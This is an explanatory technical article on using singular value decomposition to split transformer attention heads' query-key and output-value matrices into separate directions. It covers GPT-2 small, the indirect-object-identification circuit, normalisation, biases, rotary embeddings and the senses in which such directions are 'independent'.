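# Singular value decomposition of attention heads: splitting query-key and output-value matrices into separate directions

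## What an attention head computes

An attention head is a part of a transformer language model that carries information from one word of a text to another. A model has many heads, each with its own query-key matrix, which determines which words the head draws on, and output-value matrix, which determines what information it moves from them. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to write a matrix as a sum of very simple matrices, splits each one into pieces that a researcher can read or change separately. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a neural network does from the computations in its trained weights.

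A common test case is GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It is far smaller than current models, but it has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Researchers have already worked out what some of these heads do.

### One token's path through a layer

GPT-2 first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000. It gives each token a vector of 768 numbers, the sum of one vector for the token itself and one for its position in the text. This is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector that the model keeps for each token and that every layer reads from and adds to. No layer overwrites it. At any depth the vector for token $i$ is therefore an exact sum, which Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, writes as

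$$x_i = \mathrm{emb}(t_i) + \mathrm{pos}(i) + \sum_{c} \Delta_c(i),$$

where $\Delta_c(i)$ is whatever the earlier component $c$ added at that position.

Each layer consists of attention heads followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each token separately, so only the heads move information between tokens.

Before the heads read the vector, layer normalisation rescales it. The operation subtracts the mean of the 768 coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned number and adds a learned offset. With $x$ as a row vector, $d = 768$ and $\mathbf{1}$ a row of ones,

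$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{1}{\mathrm{sd}(x)}\; x\left(I - \tfrac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}^\top \mathbf{1}\right)\mathrm{diag}(\gamma) + \beta .$$

Everything here except the division by $\mathrm{sd}(x)$ is the same for every input, so an analyst can multiply it into the weight matrices that come next. The division remains, and it scales the vector by a different amount for each input without changing its direction. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that, with this approach, contributions that pass through the normalisations of different layers are hard to compare in size.

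The residual stream has no preferred axes. If we rotate the whole space and rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model behaves as before. So a single coordinate of the stream, such as number 417, has no meaning of its own, and any meaning must lie in directions.

Now take one head, and write $x_i$ for the normalised vector of token $i$. The head multiplies it by three matrices of its own, each 768 by 64, to get a query, a key and a value of 64 numbers each:

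$$q_i = x_i W_Q, \qquad k_i = x_i W_K, \qquad v_i = x_i W_V .$$

Suppose token $i$ is the one that is attending, the destination token. The head takes the inner product of its query with the key of every source token $j$ up to and including $i$ itself (GPT-2 cannot look ahead). It divides each of these scores by $\sqrt{64} = 8$ and passes the list through a softmax:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i k_j^\top / 8)}{\sum_{j' \le i} \exp(q_i k_{j'}^\top / 8)} .$$

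A softmax turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one, with larger numbers getting larger weights. For example, it turns scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0 into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights depend only on the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score leaves them unchanged.

The head then averages the values with these weights and multiplies the result by a fourth matrix, $W_O$, which is 64 by 768. This produces a vector the same size as the residual stream, which the head adds to the stream at the destination token. Most code concatenates the averaged values from all twelve heads and multiplies them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to adding twelve separate contributions, so we can describe what a single head writes to the stream.

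After the last layer, the model normalises the vector once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one column of 768 numbers for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score called a logit, which is the inner product of the normalised vector with that token's column. A final softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. A researcher can therefore take the inner product of a head's output vector with each column to see approximately which tokens' logits the head raises, ignoring the effect of the final normalisation.

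### The two products

Substitute the definitions of query and key into the score:

$$q_i k_j^\top = (x_i W_Q)(x_j W_K)^\top = x_i\, W_Q W_K^\top\, x_j^\top .$$

Do the same for the vector that the head writes:

$$\Big(\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, x_j W_V\Big) W_O = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, x_j\, W_V W_O .$$

The queries, keys and values no longer appear, which leaves two matrices. The query-key (QK) matrix $W_Q W_K^\top$ takes two residual vectors and returns a number, and the output-value (OV) matrix $W_V W_O$ takes one residual vector and returns another. Elhage and colleagues write vectors as columns, so they write the same OV map as $W_O W_V$.

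The four stored matrices matter only through these two products, because the model uses queries only with keys and values only through $W_O$. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) gives a short proof for the first pair. Replacing $W_Q$ with $W_Q P$ and $W_K$ with $W_K P^{-\top}$, for any invertible 64 by 64 matrix $P$, leaves the score unchanged, because $P$ cancels in $x_i W_Q P P^{-1} W_K^\top x_j^\top$. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) notes that one can likewise multiply $W_V$ by an invertible matrix and $W_O$ by its inverse. Two copies of GPT-2 could therefore have completely different numbers in all four matrices of a head and still produce the same output on every input. This makes it a mistake to read meaning into a single column of $W_Q$, which could have been almost anything.

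In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) treat the query-key and output-value products as the canonical description of a head, and they compare these products to match the heads of two separately trained models. The products are useful for analysis but not for running a model, because multiplying by the full products is far slower than multiplying by their small factors.

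In GPT-2 small each product is a 768 by 768 matrix, but its rank is at most 64 because the two matrices being multiplied share an inner dimension of 64. The OV matrix therefore reads from a subspace of at most 64 dimensions of the residual stream and writes to a fixed subspace of at most 64 dimensions, a twelfth of the stream. The write subspaces of all 144 heads have up to 9,216 dimensions in total, but the stream has only 768, so the heads have to share dimensions.

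Where a head looks is separate from what it copies. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which a model is run once to store every head's attention weights, then run again with the stored weights in place of fresh ones. On the second run, each head is a fixed linear map, and so is the whole route from tokens to logits in a model that has only attention layers (setting normalisation aside). They also found that this separation causes errors in small trained models. For example, if a head attends from both "in" and "at" back to an earlier "keep", and helps to predict "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", it must also raise the logits for "keep in bay" and "keep at mind", because what it copies from "keep" cannot depend on which word it attends from.

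GPT-2 also has bias terms, constant vectors that it adds to the queries, keys and values. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, expand the score with the biases in place:

$$q_i k_j^\top = x_i W_Q W_K^\top x_j^\top + x_i W_Q b_K^\top + b_Q W_K^\top x_j^\top + b_Q b_K^\top .$$

The second and fourth terms are the same for every source token, so they don't affect the softmax. The third raises the scores of certain source tokens relative to others, whichever token is attending. The attention weights sum to one, so the value bias adds the same vector at every position. Ahmad and colleagues include the biases in the matrices by putting a constant 1 in front of each residual vector and giving the matrices an extra row (and the QK matrix an extra column).

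GPT-2 adds position to the residual stream at the start, so a single QK matrix covers every pair of tokens. Newer models with rotary position embeddings instead rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) explains that this puts a rotation between $W_Q$ and $W_K$ that depends on the distance between the two tokens, so a head has a separate QK matrix for each distance. The OV matrix is unchanged.

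### A task and its heads

Much of the evidence on singular directions comes from one small task, indirect object identification (IOI). The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-2 small on 100,000 such sentences, built from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56, and gave the right name a mean probability of 49%. The 99.3% slightly overstates the model's ability, since it only compares the two names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% in its own run.

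One simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues traced a similar procedure through 26 heads, which they grouped into seven classes. They mostly did this by replacing activations with those from other sentences and measuring how the model's preference for the correct name changed. Four of the classes appear repeatedly in later work.

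| Role | Acts at | Attends to | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | "went" | the first "John" | information about the name just before |
| Duplicate-token head | the second "John" | the first "John" | a signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first stood |
| S-inhibition head | the final "to" | the second "John" | a signal that turns the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover head | the final "to" | earlier names, chiefly "Mary" | the name it attends to |

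The S in S-inhibition stands for the subject, John. The previous-token heads feed another class, the induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. In this task they play much the same role as the duplicate-token heads. A head's name gives its layer and its number within the layer, both counted from zero, so head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9. The name movers are 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, and the S-inhibition heads are 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. Two more heads, 10.7 and 11.10, counteract the name movers by lowering the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues guess that these two heads help the model hedge.

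The two products fit this account well. An S-inhibition head writes into the residual stream at the final "to", which changes $x_i$ in the name movers' score $x_i W_Q W_K^\top x_j^\top$ and lowers the score of "John" relative to "Mary". The name mover's OV matrix then copies "Mary" to that position. To test this second step, Wang and colleagues took the residual vector at a name early in the model, multiplied it by a head's OV matrix and then by the unembedding, and checked whether the same name was among the top five tokens. It was more than 95% of the time for the three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The explanation of the first step is less complete, because Wang and colleagues could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John".

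### One job or several

All these labels give each head a single role. Whether that is right depends on how a model stores information about a text. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as the tense of a verb or the gender of a name. The linear representation hypothesis holds that each feature corresponds to a direction in the model's internal space, so a residual vector is roughly a sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly the feature is present. Some features seem to need more than one dimension, as *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) mentions. In superposition, a model stores more features than it has dimensions by using nearly orthogonal directions, which causes some interference between features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in very small networks and left open how far the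 result applies to real ones.

A head that reads from 64 dimensions and writes into 64 has room for more than one feature. There is a hint of this in the IOI work, where the S-inhibition heads carry one signal about which name to avoid and another, with a larger effect, about which position to avoid.

Broader evidence supports the same conclusion, though it is rough. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to express each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. For each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, the paper examined the ten dictionary entries most strongly tied to that head. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of the heads do at least two things. Ten entries is a small sample, and the dictionary can contain mistakes. Ahmad and colleagues claim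 that the name movers in particular hold several overlapping subfunctions.

If an attention head does several things, removing it shows that the head matters, as *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) observes, but gives little evidence about which of those things was responsible. Does a head do one job or several, and if several, do its query-key and output-value matrices divide in the same way?

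## Factorising a head's two matrices

Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix of real numbers as

$$M = \sum_{k=1}^{r} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top ,$$

where $r$ is the rank of $M$. The $u_k$ are vectors of length one at right angles to each other (orthonormal), and so are the $v_k$. The singular values $\sigma_k$ are positive numbers, listed from largest to smallest. Each $u_k v_k^\top$ is a matrix of rank one, which means that all its rows are multiples of a single vector, here $v_k$. A head in GPT-2 small has two matrices of rank at most 64, so each splits into at most 64 terms. One term, meaning the pair $(u_k, v_k)$ together with $\sigma_k$, is a singular direction.

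What a singular direction does depends on which matrix it comes from. For the output-value (OV) matrix, the decomposition gives

$$x\, W_V W_O = \sum_k \sigma_k\, (x \cdot u_k)\, v_k^\top .$$

The inner product $x \cdot u_k$ measures how far the residual vector $x$ points along $u_k$, the reading direction. The head multiplies this number by $\sigma_k$ and adds that much of $v_k$, the writing direction, to its output. The inner product, which is the activation of the direction, depends on the text, while $u_k$, $\sigma_k$ and $v_k$ are properties of the trained weights.

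For the query-key (QK) matrix, it gives the score as a similar sum:

$$x_i\, W_Q W_K^\top x_j^\top = \sum_k \sigma_k\, (x_i \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot x_j) .$$

Here $u_k$ is the query-side direction and $v_k$ is the key-side direction. A term raises the score if the destination token's component along $u_k$ and the source token's component along $v_k$ have the same sign, and lowers it if they have opposite signs. If either component is zero, the term contributes nothing. GPT-2 divides scores by 8 before the softmax, so adding 8 to one token's score multiplies its attention weight relative to the other tokens by $e$ (about 2.7).

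The formulas here use row vectors and number singular directions from 1, but papers differ on both conventions. Changing from rows to columns swaps the roles of $u_k$ and $v_k$ for the OV matrix only. In the column notation of Elhage and colleagues, the $u_k$ of an OV matrix are the writing directions. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, also use columns and write the QK matrix as $W_Q^\top W_K$, but their $u_k$ are still on the query side. They count singular directions from 0, while Ahmad and colleagues count from 1, so "direction 3" can mean the fourth largest or the third.

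### A head small enough to do by hand

Take a residual stream with three coordinates and a head with two internal ones:

$$W_V = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad W_O = \begin{pmatrix}0&1&3\\0&-1&3\end{pmatrix},\quad M = W_V W_O = \begin{pmatrix}0&1&3\\0&-1&3\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The $v_k$ are the eigenvectors of $M^\top M$, and its eigenvalues are the squares of the singular values. Here $M^\top M$ is diagonal, so its eigenvalues are the diagonal entries 0, 2 and 18. The eigenvalue 18 has eigenvector $(0,0,1)$, and the eigenvalue 2 has eigenvector $(0,1,0)$. The formula $u_k = M v_k / \sigma_k$ then gives the reading directions.

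| $k$ | Singular value | Reading direction | Writing direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3\sqrt2 \approx 4.24$ | $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ | $(0,0,1)$ |
| 2 | $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$ | $(1,-1,0)/\sqrt2$ | $(0,1,0)$ |

Now pass $x = (1,0,0)$ through the head. Its inner product with each reading direction is $1/\sqrt2$. Multiplying by the singular values gives 3 and 1, so the head writes

$$3\,(0,0,1) + 1\,(0,1,0) = (0,1,3),$$

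which is the top row of $M$, as it should be. The input $(1,1,0)$ activates only direction 1 and produces $(0,0,6)$. The input $(1,-1,0)$ activates only direction 2 and produces $(0,2,0)$. The head ignores $(0,0,1)$ altogether.

If the same numbers formed a QK matrix, a destination token $(1,0,0)$ and a source token $(0,1,1)$ would have a score of 4, with 3 from direction 1 and 1 from direction 2.

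The head's internal coordinates give another way to write this matrix as a sum of two rank-one terms. The first term reads $(1,0,0)$ and writes $(0,1,3)$, and the second reads $(0,1,0)$ and writes $(0,-1,3)$. These two outputs overlap, since both contain 3 units of the last coordinate. The SVD is the decomposition in which the reading directions are at right angles to each other and the writing directions are too. When the singular values all differ, as they do here, it is unique except that $u_k$ and $v_k$ can change sign together.

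### Why the product and not its factors

It might seem simpler to decompose $W_V$ alone, since that is what the model stores. The trouble is the freedom described earlier: for any invertible 64 by 64 matrix $P$,

$$(W_V P)(P^{-1} W_O) = W_V W_O .$$

The factors on the left can have any singular values whatever, while the product and its SVD stay the same. In the small example, let $P$ be diagonal with entries $1/100$ and 1. The factors become

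$$W_V P = \begin{pmatrix}0.01&0\\0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad P^{-1}W_O = \begin{pmatrix}0&100&300\\0&-1&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

An SVD of the new $W_V$ ranks $(0,1,0)$ first and gives $(1,0,0)$ a singular value of only 0.01, which suggests that the head barely reads $(1,0,0)$. If a researcher dropped that direction as negligible, the head would write nothing for the input $(1,0,0)$ instead of $(0,1,3)$. Exchanging the two diagonal entries reverses the ranking. The 64 internal coordinates of a head therefore have no meaning on their own, and neither do the singular directions of a single factor.

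This matters in practice because several methods for compressing language models treat the factors separately. In *SVD-Attention*, Sanyal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that compressing $W_Q$ and $W_K$ one at a time puts no constraint on their product, even though the softmax depends on the two matrices only through that product, so they decompose the product instead.

One can also use this freedom to align the internal coordinates with the singular directions. The *transformer_lens.weight_processing* module of TransformerLens, an open-source library for studying transformers, includes an experimental function that does this. Let $U$ and $V$ be the matrices whose columns are the $u_k$ and $v_k$, and let $\Sigma$ be the diagonal matrix of singular values. The function replaces $W_V$ with $U\Sigma$ and $W_O$ with $V^\top$, so the vector of 64 numbers inside the head has the same length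 as the vector the head writes. For the QK matrix, there is no natural reason to put the singular values on one side, so the function splits them evenly, using $U\sqrt{\Sigma}$ for queries and $V\sqrt{\Sigma}$ for keys.

### Computing the decomposition

A direct SVD of a 768 by 768 matrix spends most of its effort on the 704 or more singular values that are zero. The stored factors offer a shortcut. QR factorisation, a standard routine, splits a tall matrix into one with orthonormal columns and a small triangular one. Apply it to $W_V$ and to the transpose of $W_O$:

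$$W_V = Q_1 T_1, \qquad W_O^\top = Q_2 T_2, \qquad W_V W_O = Q_1 \left(T_1 T_2^\top\right) Q_2^\top .$$

The matrices $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are 768 by 64, while the core $T_1 T_2^\top$ is only 64 by 64. If the SVD of the core is $A \Sigma B^\top$, the reading directions are the columns of $Q_1 A$, the writing directions are the columns of $Q_2 B$, and the singular values are the diagonal entries of $\Sigma$. This works because multiplying a matrix with orthonormal columns on the right by an orthogonal matrix keeps its columns orthonormal.

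A full SVD takes on the order of $768^3$ operations, about 450 million, while each QR step takes on the order of $768 \times 64^2$, about 3 million. The core takes even less work. The code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/FactoredMatrix.py* (2025) uses the same method, except that it takes an SVD of each thin factor instead of the QR decomposition used above. Neither version forms the large product or uses any text.

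### Keeping only the largest terms

A theorem that Eckart and Young published in 1936 explains why researchers often look at the top few directions. Let $M_m$ be the sum of the first $m$ terms. No other matrix of rank $m$ or less is closer to $M$, whether one measures distance by the spectral norm (the most that a matrix can lengthen a vector of length one) or by the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). The errors are

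$$\lVert M - M_m \rVert_2 = \sigma_{m+1}, \qquad \lVert M - M_m \rVert_F^2 = \sum_{k>m} \sigma_k^2 .$$

In the small example, the squared entries of $M$ add up to 20, and direction 1 accounts for 18 of that total, or 90%. But an approximation that keeps only direction 1 writes nothing for the input $(1,-1,0)$, while the real head writes $(0,2,0)$. The theorem weights all input directions equally, but residual vectors from real text are not spread evenly across them. If most of those vectors lay along $(1,-1,0)$, keeping direction 2 instead would approximate the head's output better.

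Sanyal and colleagues therefore rank the directions of a QK matrix by variance as well as size. They run a small sample of inputs through the model and measure how much tokens vary along $u_k$ and $v_k$. The importance of a direction is $\sigma_k$ times the geometric mean of the two variances. They include variance because the softmax is unchanged by adding the same amount to all of a query's scores. If every source token has the same component along $v_k$, the direction adds only such a constant and has no effect on attention, however large $\sigma_k$ is. Dropping a direction with large $\sigma_k$ but little effect on attention raises the spectral error above the Eckart–Young minimum, which they accept deliberately.

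Their results show that the ranking is meaningful. They tested the language model RoBERTa-base on answering questions about a passage. Discarding more than half of the average head's directions in the layers that appeared most redundant lowered its F1, a score out of 100 for overlap with the correct answer, by 0.16 points. Across their tests, truncating the layers they selected with the method lowered the score by at most 1.75 points, while truncating the same number of other layers in the same model lowered it by up to 50.

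The query-side variance is harder to justify. If every destination token has the same nonzero component along $u_k$ while the source tokens differ along $v_k$, the term favours some source tokens over others at every destination position, much as a query bias does. Its importance score is still zero, because the query-side variance is zero.

### Layer normalisation and biases

So far the head has been two fixed matrices acting on normalised vectors. To relate singular directions to the residual stream itself, an analyst has to move the fixed parts of layer normalisation into the weights. In the notation used earlier for layer normalisation, the new query weights and bias are

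$$\widetilde W_Q = \left(I - \tfrac1d \mathbf{1}^\top\mathbf{1}\right)\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\, W_Q , \qquad \tilde b_Q = b_Q + \beta W_Q ,$$

and keys and values work the same way. The input is then the residual vector divided by its standard deviation. Many newer models use RMS normalisation, which neither subtracts the mean nor adds an offset, so only $\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)$ goes into the weights.

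Folding $\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)$ into the weights changes their singular values and directions, because it stretches some coordinates more than others. Comparing a reading direction with an earlier head's output makes sense only if the direction comes from the folded weights. TransformerLens folds the weights by default. The division by the standard deviation is less of a problem, because for a given pair of tokens it scales every term of the score by the same factor. Leaving biases aside, each direction's share of the score stays the same.

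A matrix alone cannot add a constant, which is why Ahmad and colleagues put a 1 in front of every residual vector. Their enlarged matrices are

$$W^{QK}_{\mathrm{aug}} = \begin{pmatrix} b_Q b_K^\top & b_Q W_K^\top \\ W_Q b_K^\top & W_Q W_K^\top \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^{OV}_{\mathrm{aug}} = \begin{pmatrix} b_V W_O + \tfrac{1}{12} b_O \\ W_V W_O \end{pmatrix}.$$

In GPT-2 small, $W^{QK}_{\mathrm{aug}}$ is 769 by 769 and $W^{OV}_{\mathrm{aug}}$ is 769 by 768. The score is $[1, x_i]\, W^{QK}_{\mathrm{aug}}\, [1, x_j]^\top$, and the head's output is $[1, \sum_j \alpha_{ij} x_j]\, W^{OV}_{\mathrm{aug}}$. The output bias $b_O$ belongs to the whole layer, so Ahmad and colleagues give each of the twelve heads an equal share of it. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco and Crovella, 2024) uses the same QK matrix with the constant coordinate last, which only reorders its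 rows and columns.

The enlarged QK matrix still has rank at most 64, because it is the product of $W_Q$ with an added bias row and $W_K^\top$ with an added bias column. The enlarged OV matrix can have rank 65, because $b_O$ need not lie in the space that the head writes to.

The augmented form reproduces the scores and outputs exactly, but its singular directions depend partly on arbitrary choices. The constant could be 10 instead of 1, with the bias entries scaled down to compensate, which would change the SVD but not the head's behaviour. The left-hand column of $W^{QK}_{\mathrm{aug}}$ also affects the singular values and directions, even though the softmax cancels the two bias terms it holds. The $u_k$ are now orthonormal as vectors of 769 numbers, so their parts in the residual stream need not be orthogonal.

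Biases are easy to handle for the OV matrix, because TransformerLens can move the value biases of all the heads into the layer's output bias without changing $W_V W_O$.

### Rotary position embeddings

*Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) describes rotary position embeddings as the most common way to encode position in the attention designs that large models use. Inside the head, the model groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Pair $\ell$ rotates by $\theta_\ell = b^{-2\ell/d_h}$ radians per token, where $d_h$ is the number of coordinates in the head, $\ell$ runs from 0 to $d_h/2-1$, and $b$ is a constant called the base. For 64 coordinates and a base of 10,000, the fastest pair turns by one radian per token, and the slowest needs about 47,000 tokens for a full turn.

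Write $R_t$ for the rotation at position $t$. Undoing one rotation after another leaves a rotation by the difference in position, so the score is

$$(x_i W_Q R_i)(x_j W_K R_j)^\top = x_i\, W_Q R_{i-j} W_K^\top\, x_j^\top .$$

The singular directions of the matrix in the middle therefore change with the distance $i-j$. A head with two coordinates shows how much. Let $W_Q$ and $W_K$ both be diagonal with entries 2 and 1. At distance zero, and at a distance where the rotation is a quarter turn, the QK matrices are

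$$\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \begin{pmatrix}0&-2\\2&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

At distance zero, the singular values are 4 and 1, and the head compares the first coordinate of the destination token with the first coordinate of the source token. After a quarter turn, both singular values are 2, and the head compares the first coordinate of one token with the second coordinate of the other.

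Rotation changes how the head matches the directions it can read, but it can't make the head read new ones. Sanyal and colleagues show that, at every distance, the query-side directions lie in the column span of $W_Q$, the key-side directions lie in the column span of $W_K$, and the rank never exceeds $d_h$. They use this to justify decomposing only the distance-zero matrix $W_Q W_K^\top$ and letting it represent the matrices at all distances.

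They tested the shortcut on Llama-2-7B by discarding low-scoring directions. In layers 8 to 11, which their method marked as redundant, this raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 5.47 to 5.58. In layers 4 to 7, which it did not mark, perplexity rose to 8.11. This is good evidence that the distance-zero matrix can be used to find layers with redundant directions, but much weaker evidence that a particular pair $(u_k, v_k)$ describes what the head matches at a distance of 50 tokens.

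Rotary embeddings also remove most of the freedom to change a head's internal coordinates. If a matrix $P$ and its inverse are inserted between $W_Q$ and $W_K^\top$, the rotation now sits between them, and they cancel only if $P$ commutes with every rotation. When the angles are distinct, $P$ can only rotate and rescale within each pair of coordinates. The internal coordinates of queries and keys in a rotary model therefore carry some meaning, since each pair rotates at its own speed.

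For the same reason, replacing the stored weights with $U\sqrt{\Sigma}$ and $V\sqrt{\Sigma}$, as Sanyal and colleagues write it, generally preserves the original scores only at distance zero, even if one keeps every direction. It is safer to project the residual vectors onto the chosen directions and then apply the original $W_Q$ and $W_K$.

In models with partial rotary embeddings, only some of the query and key coordinates rotate, as *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) explains. The QK matrix is then the sum of a part that depends on the distance between tokens and a part that does not. The second part is a single fixed matrix, so one can decompose it as in GPT-2.

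### Moving bias and rotation into the tokens

A different approach keeps $W_Q W_K^\top$ fixed and changes the vectors on either side of it. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) introduced it as part of ACC++, a method that traces which earlier components cause a head to attend where it does. ACC++ needs one SVD per head, whereas their previous method, ACC, added a constant coordinate for biases and used a separate QK matrix for each position.

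The construction relies on the pseudoinverse $W_Q^{+}$, a 64 by 768 matrix that satisfies $W_Q^{+} W_Q = I$. It takes a query and returns a residual vector that would produce that query. In row-vector notation, the destination and source tokens become

$$x_i^{Q} = \left(x_i + b_Q W_Q^{+}\right) W_Q R_i W_Q^{+}, \qquad x_j^{K} = \left(x_j + b_K W_K^{+}\right) W_K R_j W_K^{+} .$$

Read the formula for the destination token from left to right. It adds the residual vector that $W_Q$ would turn into the query bias, computes the query, rotates it, and converts the result back into a residual vector. Multiplying by $W_Q$ once more gives $(x_i W_Q + b_Q) R_i$, exactly the query that the model uses. The same holds for the key, so

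$$x_i^{Q}\, W_Q W_K^\top \left(x_j^{K}\right)^\top$$

equals the true score. For GPT-2 the rotation is absent and only the bias terms remain. For Gemma-2 there is a rotation and no bias, and Pythia needs both.

This assumes that the 64 columns of $W_Q$ are linearly independent, as are those of $W_K$. Otherwise $W_Q^{+} W_Q$ is not the identity. If the columns are nearly dependent, rounding errors will make the result inaccurate. Franco and colleagues checked this with the condition number, the ratio of a matrix's largest singular value to its smallest. It was below 1,000 for every head in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, and usually far lower.

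For biases this is tidier than the augmented matrix, since the singular directions stay in the residual stream and nobody has to choose the size of a constant. It helps less with rotation, because the dependence on position has moved from the matrix to the activations. In the two-coordinate head, suppose both tokens are $(1,0)$ and share a position, so the score is 4 whatever that position is. Direction 1 supplies the whole score at position zero, but direction 2 supplies it at a position where the rotation is a quarter turn. Adding text to the start of a prompt can therefore change which singular directions account for a score without changing the score. That is manageable when tracing a single prompt, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to average a direction's activation over many positions and give it one meaning.

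### Shared keys and normalised queries

In GPT-2 every head has its own keys and values. In grouped-query attention, as *Tensor Decomposition of Transformer Key-Value Caches* (2026) describes it, several query heads share one key-value head, which leaves fewer keys and values to store. If query head $h$ belongs to group $g$, its matrices (before any rotation) are

$$W_Q^{h} \left(W_K^{g}\right)^\top \qquad\text{and}\qquad W_V^{g}\, W_O^{h} .$$

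Each query head still has its own QK and OV matrices, and the SVD applies to them as before. But all the heads in a group take their key-side directions from the subspace that $W_K^g$ reads, and their OV reading directions from the subspace that $W_V^g$ reads. If two heads in a group read similar things, this sharing may be the whole explanation. Editing is also less local, because changing the stored $W_K^g$ or $W_V^g$ affects every head in the group. Sanyal and colleagues leave this case to future work.

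Query-key normalisation, which some newer models use, is a more serious obstacle. The model divides each query and each key by its own root-mean-square size and multiplies the coordinates by learned numbers $g_Q$ and $g_K$ before taking the inner product. Leaving out biases, the score becomes

$$\frac{x_i\, W_Q\, \mathrm{diag}(g_Q)\, R_{i-j}\, \mathrm{diag}(g_K)\, W_K^\top\, x_j^\top}{\mathrm{rms}(x_i W_Q)\; \mathrm{rms}(x_j W_K)} .$$

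The learned numbers can go into the weights, but the denominator depends on the tokens. Its query part is the same for every source token, so it makes attention sharper or flatter without changing the order of the scores. Its key part differs between source tokens and can change the order. The numerator still splits into singular directions, but removing one of them from a residual vector can also change the denominator, so the score no longer falls by exactly that direction's term. Singular values are also harder to compare between heads, because doubling every entry of $W_K$ doubles them all but leaves attention unchanged.

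## What "independent" means for singular directions

Ahmad and colleagues write that singular vectors "isolate independent computational units" inside a component. The reasoning behind this kind of claim is that the directions are orthogonal and therefore do not interfere with each other, so each one is a separate computation. But they acknowledge in the paper's limitations that the link between singular directions and meaningful subroutines "lacks formal justification".

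The meaning of "independent" changes between the start of the argument and the end. The word can mean at least five things, and the SVD guarantees only some of them.

| Sense | Meaning | Does the SVD guarantee it? |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonality | The $u_k$ are at right angles to each other, and so are the $v_k$ | Yes |
| Additivity | Each direction adds its own term, whatever the others add | Yes for OV output at fixed attention and for QK scores, no for attention weights |
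| Unique identification | The matrix has no other SVD | Only if the singular values differ, and only up to sign |
| Statistical independence | One direction's activation gives no information about another's | No |
| Separate function | Each direction does one job in the model | No |

### Orthogonality and additivity

Because the reading directions are orthogonal, moving a residual vector along $u_2$ doesn't change its activation on $u_1$. The writing directions are also orthogonal, so the squared length of the output is the sum of the squares of the amounts written along each one. Given the input $(1,0,0)$, the small head from the previous section writes 3 units along one direction and 1 unit along the other, and the squared length of its output is $9 + 1 = 10$.

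Only directions on the same side of a matrix have to be orthogonal. Sanyal and colleagues note that the query-side and key-side bases of a QK matrix generally differ. The reading and writing directions of an OV matrix generally differ too. In the small head, the vector that direction 2 writes, $(0,1,0)$, is at 45 degrees to the vector that direction 1 reads, $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$. Directions from different heads don't have to be orthogonal either, and in GPT-2 small they can't all be, because its 144 heads share 768 dimensions.

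Later parts of the model can also combine what a head writes along orthogonal directions. For example, a later head that reads along $(0,1,1)/\sqrt2$ reduces the output $(0,1,3)$ to a single number, $4/\sqrt2 \approx 2.83$, to which both directions contribute. A token's logit can combine directions in the same way, because the token's column in the unembedding matrix can overlap with many writing directions.

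Additivity is easiest to see in the OV matrix. The vector that a head writes at destination token $i$ is

$$\sum_k \sigma_k \Big(\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, x_j \cdot u_k\Big) v_k^\top .$$

With the attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ fixed, deleting one term leaves the others unchanged. In the small head, deleting direction 1 turns $(0,1,3)$ into $(0,1,0)$, and deleting direction 2 turns it into $(0,0,3)$. Deleting an OV direction can't change the same head's attention weights for the same input, because the head computes them from its QK matrix. But it can change the attention weights of later heads, which receive a different residual stream.

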